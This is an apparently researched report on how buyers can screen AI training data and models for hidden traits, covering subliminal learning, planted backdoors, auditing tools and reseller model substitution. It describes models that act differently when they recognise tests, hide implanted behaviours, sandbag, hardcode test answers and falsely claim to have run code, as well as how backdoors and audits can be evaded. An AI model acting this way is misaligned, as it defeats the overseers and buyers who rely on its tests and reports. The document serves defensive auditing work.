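*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned the main claim. Nief and colleagues had trained students of every rank at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Low ranks need larger steps, so those students had barely changed. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named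 the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

Full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly once the researchers supplied 500,000 different lists, but repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. The researchers suggest that restricting how a model can change, or giving it more varied data, favours simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to match its output than memorising each list. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small model, Pythia-160M.

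Part of the case for fragility remains. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training, so their results do not contradict the finding about context. Nief and colleagues could not test Cloud's strongest results because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if LoRA were necessary, many buyers would still be exposed because they use LoRA to save money.

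Later work has also weakened the condition that teacher and student must share a base model. Tang and colleagues compared Pythia models that differed only in their initial weights or the order of their pretraining data. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students beat every control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and data order, 19% did, typically by less than one point. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' command of language. Using a different base model therefore seems to reduce the risk considerably but not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes transfer as most consistent within one model, but possible across models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

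Favourite animals are simple traits, and a buyer worries more about behaviour such as cheating. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number lists from a teacher model that cheated in a computer chess task. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A backdoor also partly transferred. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to prompts with men's names, although the student's training data contained no names and no French.

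In both of these experiments, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. A dataset of plain text may therefore be less dangerous. But in another experiment, training on ordinary written answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, so plain text can transmit a skill as well as a preference.

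Someone may also plant a hidden trait on purpose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some planted traits survived every data-level filter they tried and passed between model families. Feng and colleagues cite later investigations which found that this data keeps subtle traces of the trait, and that people and language models can often identify them by reading. A reader may therefore find a trait that the filters missed, and the traces may be what allowed the trait to pass between models.

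Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed the Nature study, told Live Science that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies, and in such accidents neither the seller nor the buyer would know about the trait.

### Ordinary text with unexpected effects

A buyer could refuse lists of random numbers, but many of the 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues collected are harder to refuse because they look like normal training material. Each dataset consists of about 150 prompts and responses and makes a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

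To score how natural the datasets looked, Ye and colleagues showed a language model two at a time and asked which looked more like part of a real training collection. They turned the answers into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If two datasets have ratings N₁ and N₂, the estimated probability that the judge picks the first is

exp(N₁) / (exp(N₁) + exp(N₂)).

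Many of the datasets scored as high as Tulu-3, a real fine-tuning dataset, while the insecure-code examples that made models misbehave scored far lower.

Ye and colleagues measured surprise in two ways. In the open-ended test, a language model read part of a dataset and listed four possible side effects. A second model scored how closely each guess matched the actual behaviour, and the surprise score was one minus the highest match score. None of the four guesses matched for 19% of the collection. In the multiple-choice test, three models each picked a behaviour from a list, and the surprise score was the share of models that picked wrongly. All three were wrong for 20% of the collection.

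Ye and colleagues then compared these scores with people's predictions. They recruited 25 machine learning researchers and excluded four who missed the obvious behaviour in a test dataset. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. For each dataset, they saw ten examples, could open all 150, and chose from the eight behaviours. The median time was 2.6 minutes. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model.

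Lenient scoring inflates both figures. Most of the datasets induce several behaviours, and Ye and colleagues counted any of them as correct, so random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. If only each dataset's intended behaviour counts, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and the model in 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Someone who always gave that answer without reading the data would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers scored. The model's 57% score for identifying the intended behaviour is better evidence that it learned something from the text.

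The researchers' accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they knew roughly when they were guessing. They predicted worst on the most natural-looking datasets, which are the ones that look normal enough to buy. Among datasets with the same surprise score, their accuracy was 22 points above chance on the least natural ones and only 7 points above chance on the most natural.

### Why 86% is not a detection rate

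A buyer needs to know how often a reader would flag a tainted dataset and how often they would flag a clean one. The study did not measure the second rate, because every dataset had a side effect and participants only had to identify it. A participant who was as suspicious of clean datasets as of tainted ones could still have done well.

False alarms matter a great deal when most datasets are clean. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 datasets are tainted, and that a reader flags 86% of the tainted ones and 20% of the clean ones. The reader would flag 43 tainted datasets and 190 clean ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. The 20% is an assumption, but a buyer needs a false-alarm rate to work out how likely a flagged dataset is to be tainted.

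The participants also had a list of eight behaviours. A real buyer has no such list, and the behaviour that matters may be one nobody has thought of. But a buyer could spend days on a dataset instead of 2.6 minutes, and could ask the supplier about anything that looked odd. Commercial datasets are much larger than 150 examples, though, so a buyer would read a smaller share of each one. Ye and colleagues also chose their datasets for having side effects, rather than drawing them from what suppliers sell.

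### Tools for screening data before training

Language models are the easiest of these tools to use, and Ye's results suggest that they read ordinary text better than people do. But larger models were not always better, and asking several models does not help when they all miss the same thing, as three did for a fifth of the collection. Cloud's model-based classifiers failed on number lists. A language model can recognise a suspicious pattern in a text's meaning, but it has little evidence to use if the trait is not in the meaning.

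An auditor can instead examine a model's internals using persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 and Ye and colleagues list among the methods for screening data. The auditor finds the direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates, for example, flattering answers from ordinary ones, then measures how far each training response points in that direction. Chen and colleagues reported that this could flag both whole datasets and single examples that would shift a model's character. Because someone must name the trait in advance, the method suits a buyer worried about a few specific traits better than one who wants to know whether anything is wrong.

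Research suggests that internal measurements might find traits that a buyer cannot find by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a single steering vector, meaning a fixed quantity added to the model's activations, closely approximates the instruction that gives a teacher its trait. The student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the direction in which such data would push a model's training correlates with the teacher's vector, and describes this as promising for auditing data. But Hadley and Gultepe knew the teacher's vector because they had put it there, whereas a buyer would have to guess which vectors to check.

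The most direct method is a trial fine-tune, in which the buyer trains a small model on the data and tests it for unwanted behaviour. The buyer doesn't need a theory of how the data transmits the trait. Ye and colleagues found their datasets' effects in one small model, then repeated the training on five others, the largest with 14 billion parameters. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour also increased in all five. The share ranged from 55% for a behaviour about drunk driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona.

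However, the datasets that readers miss also carry over to other models less reliably. Of the datasets that the three language models predicted correctly, 84% affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those that all three got wrong. A clean trial on the small model is also weaker evidence than the 72% figure suggests. That figure is the share of datasets known to affect the small model that also affect larger ones. A buyer with a clean trial needs to know how many datasets that harm the large model leave the small one unchanged, which can't be measured from a collection in which every dataset affects the small model.

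The design of the trial matters as much as the size of the model. Feng and colleagues conclude that an audit must consider how the buyer will use the data, because the same dataset can do little under one training method and a lot under another. Their results show several ways in which a trial could miss a trait:

- A full fine-tune on 25,800 number lists showed almost nothing, while a rank-1 fine-tune on the same lists showed a strong effect. A buyer who wants a sensitive test should therefore include a low rank, with a well-chosen learning rate, although some complex traits may need a higher one.
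- Students at higher ranks barely picked up the trait from 10,000 lists but did so strongly from 500,000. A trial on a supplier's free sample could come out clean when the full dataset would not.
- Many students gave "Qwen" as a one-word answer to the question about their favourite animal, yet mentioned their teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. Testing only with direct questions can therefore miss most of the effect.

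If the buyer's own model shares a base with the teacher model that generated the data, the small model should too, because subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base. Nief's student models often showed the trait only with the original system prompt, so testers should use both the training prompt and the one customers will use. They should also repeat the trial, because some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues collected did not reproduce their side effects when the researchers trained on them again.

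After a trial, a buyer can compare the model's activations, as well as its answers, before and after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in the activations, which researchers can use to identify the subject. That could expose a dataset whose real subject differs from its label. For number lists from a biased teacher, a trace that revealed only the subject would not help, because the buyer already knows the data is numbers. Testing a trained model for hidden traits is a larger problem with its own methods, whether the model comes from a trial or from a seller.

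### What to ask the supplier

Much of the risk depends on how the supplier made the data, which a buyer can't learn by reading it. The most useful fact is probably which model generated the data, including the base model and checkpoint. A buyer who plans to fine-tune the same base model should be more suspicious of the data than a buyer using an unrelated one. If several models generated the data, the buyer needs to know which model wrote which part, because a small share from a model related to the buyer's could matter more than the rest.

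Besides the name of the teacher model, a buyer should ask for its system prompt and details of any fine-tuning that came before the data was generated. Cloud's owl-loving teacher and its control were the same model with different instructions. Good test scores for the teacher are not enough either. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how those preferences had appeared in the teachers' own training documents. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires looking at its training data as well as its behaviour.

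Data that people wrote can carry a model's influence if a model chose which parts to keep. Feng and colleagues transferred a love of owls by training on pairs of responses that a biased model had selected from existing preference datasets but had not written. A supplier could honestly describe a dataset as human-written even if a model had selected its contents, so buyers should ask which models filtered, ranked or scored the data, and what the supplier discarded.

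A buyer should also find out whether the data includes the teacher's token probabilities. In Dubiński's experiments, student models picked up several traits more strongly from probabilities than from text. Tang and colleagues also had the student write the text and the teacher supply probabilities for it. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in some comparisons a teacher built on another model had more effect than one built on the student's own. For a developer who trains on probabilities, choosing a teacher with a different base model may offer little protection.

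Finally, the buyer can ask about the supplier's trial fine-tunes, including which models and training settings it used, how much of the data it trained on, and which behaviours it tested for. A supplier that says "We tested it and found nothing" could have run a careful series of trials or a single one on an unrelated model.

A supplier can answer all these questions before the sale without handing over the dataset, which partly avoids Arrow's problem that letting a buyer inspect information gives it away. But the supplier has to reveal its methods, which it may regard as a trade secret, and the buyer has to trust its answers unless it can prove which model generated the data.

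## Can a buyer find a hidden trait by testing the model?

A buyer of a finished model usually can't read its training data, so the buyer must look for hidden traits in the model's behaviour or, with access to the weights, in its internals. The same methods work on a model from a trial fine-tune. The simplest method is to send the model many prompts and check the answers.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

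Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction r of the prompts that a buyer will send it. If the buyer draws n test prompts independently from the same population, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a customer who sends 100,000 requests a day could still get 100 failures daily.

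The formula assumes that whoever checks the answers notices every failure. If a failure that would occur in use has only a chance d of occurring and being noticed in the test, the bound becomes 3/(nd). For example, a reviewer who misses half of the security flaws in a model's code, and finds none in 3,000 tests, can only conclude that the rate is below 0.2%. The tests must also be independent. A buyer who tests a model on 3,000 rewordings of ten questions learns a lot about how it handles those ten questions but little about anything else.

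More seriously, the bound covers only inputs like those tested. The coding model writes unsafe programs when a request names a certain company. If one request in 100,000 names that company, 3,000 tests have about a 3% chance of including one. The average failure rate is below 0.1%, but this gives the buyer little protection, because whoever planted the backdoor can send the trigger at any time.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of ordinary applications, but the company could still sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few digits of their details and guarantees approval.

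### When the model recognises the test

Sampling also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may be false if the model can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, they asked a model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark. They scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

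The researchers summarised the results using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record has a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Models released since then may do better.

These figures measure what models can recognise when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Only acting on it biases the buyer's results, but a buyer who reads the model's written reasoning sees only whether the model says it recognises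 the test.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), telling a model that it was in a safety test made it refuse harmful requests more often, in all four models and six languages studied. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, but cites experiments in which reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly.

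The effect on the 3/n bound can be large. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a buyer's tests and behaves well whenever it does. Then d is 0.1, and 3,000 clean tests show only that the failure rate in use is below 1%, not 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, d is zero and the tests give no bound at all. A buyer rarely knows d and can't get it from an AUROC, which measures how well the model recognises tests, not what it does afterwards.

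A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that its actions there have no real consequences. The seller of a good model could then lose a sale.

A seller who knows the buyer's tests can make the results less reliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes models that scored as safer after fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations are designed, although the models never mentioned being tested. A seller might do this deliberately, or by accident if its training data contains descriptions of published tests. Buyers should therefore keep some tests private. They can also use their own past requests as prompts, which should be harder to tell from real use than a public benchmark. A buyer with the weights can also try altering the internal signals that represent test recognition, as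 researchers have done to change models' behaviour.

### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

Random prompts rarely trigger a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, so an auditor does better to follow up clues. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of models for measuring how well this works. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

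The researchers implanted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Many of the resulting models readily revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using two methods. The milder method, supervised fine-tuning, used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised answers that did. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training models not to reveal them produced 56 models.

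The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and succeeded if any matched the real behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
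|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many fragments of text, and the target continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's next message instead of its own answer | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target continues answers whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations that Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent, has already held with the target | 30.9% |
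| Honesty steering | The tool alters the target's activations to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, can help an auditor find a trigger without guessing it. With chat alone, the agent rarely identified the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. With user sampling, that model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both versions had received the milder training against admitting the behaviour.

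The averages combine very different success rates for different training methods. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. Across all the tools, success averaged 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder suppression and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger suppression. In that hardest group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. A buyer usually doesn't know which method a seller used, and a seller with something to hide could choose the one that is hardest to audit.

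Good tools often failed to help the agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three causes:

- The agent often left tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool, and the three sampling tools without helpers did no better than ordinary chat.
- Some tools distracted it. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.
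- It sometimes had the right clue but drew no useful conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

A buyer should therefore test the whole auditing process, not only its parts. The gap may narrow as agents improve, and some much stronger than Haiku 4.5 already exist.

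All 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues tested had a hidden behaviour, so they did not measure false alarms. Ye and colleagues did not measure them for their datasets either. The agent would name ten suspicions even for a clean model, and someone would have to check them. The implanted behaviours may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces.

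In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later reported a higher success rate by training models to describe themselves. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to have known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on, a LoRA adapter, that made each copy state its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a suspect model built on the same base. With it, the investigator agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

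The adapter also raises many false alarms, because it tends to describe behaviours from its own training that the suspect model doesn't have. In one test by Shenoy and colleagues, the adapter reported sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to sandbag, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that were not.

### Making a faint trait easier to see

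Some models reveal a bias only when its subject comes up. An auditor who doesn't think to ask about soft drinks will not notice that a model favours Fanta. However, the training that created the bias also slightly changes the probabilities that the model gives to words on other subjects. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, published in July, use those small changes as follows:

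1. Take the base model from which the seller made the suspect model, and freeze its weights.
2. Attach a "cartridge", a small set of trainable numbers that acts on the model like a short hidden prompt.
3. Train the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary prompts until the base model's output probabilities match the suspect model's as closely as possible.
4. Give the base model with its cartridge to an auditing agent.

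For a prompt x and a possible next token y, the change that the cartridge tries to copy is

Δ(y, x) = log π_S(y | x) − log π_0(y | x),

up to a constant, where π_S and π_0 are the probabilities given by the suspect and base models. Talaei and colleagues treat Δ as the sum of a bias, which pushes in much the same direction on every prompt, and many scattered changes that mask it on unrelated subjects. A small cartridge can't copy everything, so it copies mostly the bias. The model with the cartridge then mentions Fanta where the suspect model would not. A larger adapter has room to copy the masking too, which explains why LoRA adapters and full copies of the model worked much less well. Among cartridges the size of 4 to 64 tokens, 16 tokens worked best.

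Talaei and colleagues tested the method on models with a hidden preference for owls or for Fanta. They ran 30 audits of each model and counted how many identified the bias.

| Model and bias | Petri, suspect model | Petri, with cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

AuditBench's investigator agent also did better on the Llama models, going from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. The method still worked after further training on mathematics, with Petri finding the love of owls in 28 of 30 audits.

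Two features of the experiment favoured the method. The researchers told Petri to look for preferences, which its standard instructions do not cover. They also created the biases by training a model to imitate a copy of itself that had a hidden prompt, and cartridges are well suited to recovering the effect of such a prompt. They warn that the method may work less well on backdoors with triggers, which may not shift the model's behaviour in one consistent direction. A buyer would also need to know how often an auditor reports a bias when using a cartridge made from a harmlessly fine-tuned model.

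### Testing for a behaviour the buyer fears

A buyer may instead have a specific worry, for example that a model invents sources. Kane, Jiao and colleagues test for such a behaviour by trying to teach it to the model, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some context to learn it with less training than a model that doesn't.

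The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, but lets only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters change. The result is

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them),

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. The auditor then repeats the procedure on a comparison model, or on the same model with unrelated behaviours. A high R next to low ones suggests that the behaviour was already there. The fraction matters, because with too few parameters no model learns anything, and with too many every model learns the behaviour.

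Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. This is a simple version of a model that behaves well in tests. Ten prompting attacks produced the hidden behaviour about as often in these models as in clean ones, but fine-tuning 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their clean counterparts.

The researchers then tested the method on AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B. They decided beforehand to include a model only if it showed its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen3 14B. Seven of the 13 models they screened qualified, and the method worked on all seven. The training examples only needed to be related to the hidden behaviour. For example, for a model that was sceptical of AI laws, they used answers that dismissed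 an AI company's internal safety checks.

Seven successes out of seven is promising, but the sample is small. Even if the seven models had been chosen at random, the exact formula behind the 3/n rule would leave a failure rate of up to 35% plausible. But they were chosen because they showed their behaviour clearly. The six that did not qualify include the models with a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of promoting themselves, the sort of traits a buyer might have most trouble noticing.

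The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code. With 5% of the trainable parameters, its score for this behaviour reached 64% of the full-training level. Its scores for two comparison behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made the model fabricate results but none that produced the other two behaviours.

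Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, so a buyer would learn that a model can invent sources but not when it does so. A seller could reasonably object that the training had created the behaviour, and the buyer could respond only by pointing to the comparison with other models.

### What the seller has to allow

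These methods need different kinds of access, and the seller decides which to grant.

| Access | What the buyer can do with it | What else the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers only | Sample answers, or run an investigator agent | Prompts that resemble real use |
| Control over the text format | Text completion, user sampling and prefilling | A helper model to write many inputs |
| Output probabilities | Distill to Detect | The base model |
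| Fine-tuning through the seller's service | Limited-parameter fine-tuning, if the service lets customers restrict which parameters change | Examples of the feared behaviour and a model or behaviour for comparison |
| Weights | All of the above, plus steering and introspection adapters | For an adapter, many trained copies of the same base model |

The best tools in AuditBench did not use the model's internals. On average, tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made results worse on the models trained more strongly not to admit their hidden traits. A buyer who can't get the weights might therefore gain a lot by asking for less, such as permission to have the model continue raw text. Many sellers could allow this for a short trial without handing over the weights.

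Having the weights still helps, because the buyer can run any of these tests without the seller watching or adapting to them. A buyer that tests through an API must also check that the model it later receives is the one it tested.

A seller's refusal to share weights or detailed output probabilities is hard to interpret, because an honest seller also has reason to protect its weights, and the probabilities would help a competitor train an imitation. The two sides could instead let an outside auditor they both trust examine the model. Even a cooperative seller may have no clean base model to supply, because a developer that trained its model from scratch has no earlier version without the trait.

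### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Full access does not guarantee that a buyer can find a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They compare a clean classifier h, produced by ordinary training, with a backdoored one, h′. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A flags h′] − Pr[A flags h]|

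is negligible. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The first probability is the test's power, meaning its chance of flagging a bad good, and the second is its false-alarm rate. For an undetectable backdoor the two are practically equal, so a flag tells the buyer nothing about whether the model is bad.

They proved two main results, which rest on different assumptions:

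- If one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that a buyer who can only send it inputs has no efficient way to detect the change. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.
- If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even in the worst case, some backdoors stay undetectable to a buyer who has the weights and the training data. The proof covers a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. The researchers give a similar result for another simple network under a different assumption.

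The result for a buyer with full access does not extend to today's language models, which have many layers and adjust all of them in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. But if its assumptions hold, the result rules out any general guarantee that a good enough scanner will find every backdoor.

In the full-access case, the trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A buyer who checked the training procedure but not the source of randomness would miss this. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because the researchers showed that the type in their first result can survive it unchanged. They suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disable a backdoor even if the buyer never finds it. But the buyer has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and too much noise makes the model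 less accurate.

### Backdoors that enter through labels

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko proved a more encouraging result for a different kind of backdoor. An attacker adds training examples in which inputs with a trigger lead to a bad response and other inputs do not. The trigger may be a writing style or a combination of words, and the rule that defines it may be complicated and secret, but the model can learn that rule only from these labelled examples.

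The proof supposes that an attacker trains a model on m labelled examples and that the model then responds correctly to new triggers and new harmless inputs. The training procedure must have learned the rule from those m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of its own can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

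Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from harmless lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples, but on new lists both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance.

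This result doesn't contradict Goldwasser's, because her team's attacker changes the model directly or tampers with the randomness of training. Kaneko also proves only that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule, not that the defender can detect a backdoor. The defender needs the weights and a representative set of triggers, which a buyer is unlikely to have before purchase. The result is more useful after an incident, when a buyer has collected some triggers and wants to block others that follow the same rule.

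A buyer can sometimes find triggers from the weights alone. Kaneko used an existing search method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers for models whose backdoor required a set of specific strings to appear together. When the backdoor required one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than it did with perfect labels. It generally needed more for three to eight strings, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

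The seller's role determines how far the result protects a buyer. A company that sells weights controls the whole training process, and the buyer can't tell whether it planted a backdoor through labels or in some other way. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A developer that buys data and trains its own model controls the weights and the random numbers, which leaves a malicious supplier fewer options. But the supplier still chooses the inputs as well as the labels, and the proof does not cover inputs designed to carry information about a secret rule. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such inputs to make its trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover.

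## How can a buyer tell whether the named model is the one delivered?

Testing a model before purchase helps only if the buyer then receives the same model. Model substitution is a hidden action that an API provider can take on any request. The provider can let customers test the real model, then swap in a cheaper one after they sign the contract.

A seller can save considerably by substituting a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, list OpenAI's September 2026 output prices as $10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that bills for Sol but sends one request in ten to Luna would cut its output bill by about 9.5%. A company that runs open-weight models on its own machines can save by quantising them (storing their weights with fewer bits). Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You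 Pay For?*, add that some substitutions may be less calculated, as when an overloaded provider reroutes requests to a less busy model.

No single answer reveals the swap, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A weak model sometimes writes a good answer and a strong one sometimes writes a bad one. If the provider uses a substitute for a share ρ of requests, the probability that a customer who sends prompt x gets answer y is

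P(y | x) = (1 − ρ) P_named(y | x) + ρ P_substitute(y | x).

Either the named model or a substitute could have written almost any single answer, so a buyer has to look for evidence in the pattern across many answers. If the provider sends only a small share of requests to the substitute, that pattern is close to an honest provider's. A provider that recognises a well-known test can also answer it with the named model and use the substitute for everything else.

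### An audit of unofficial resellers

The best field evidence on substitution comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studies what it calls shadow APIs. These services resell closed models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the developer does not offer them, and do not document where their access comes from. The paper identifies 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

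Zhang and colleagues audited three of the services in depth. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so there were 24 endpoints, each being one model offered by one service. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a few crafted questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the named model. At three more, the closest match was the named model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

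Chance is unlikely to explain all 11 failures. When the researchers ran LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one failure on average. But that check used only three honest endpoints, so the error rate could be higher for other models.

The largest drop in quality came from a model that LLMmap identified correctly, so a buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed it. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical benchmark, through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money.

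At two resellers in the audit, LLMmap matched the model sold as GPT-5 most closely to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, and such a small model should have done much worse. Both matches were weak, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5. LLMmap can only return models in its reference set, so the resellers may have been using some other model, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

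These cases show why Zhang and colleagues separate inconsistent behaviour from evidence of substitution. A gap in accuracy, speed or wording shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official one, but it does not reveal the cause. They speak of substitution only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model. Even then, they treat the match as support rather than proof and draw no conclusion about the reseller's intentions.

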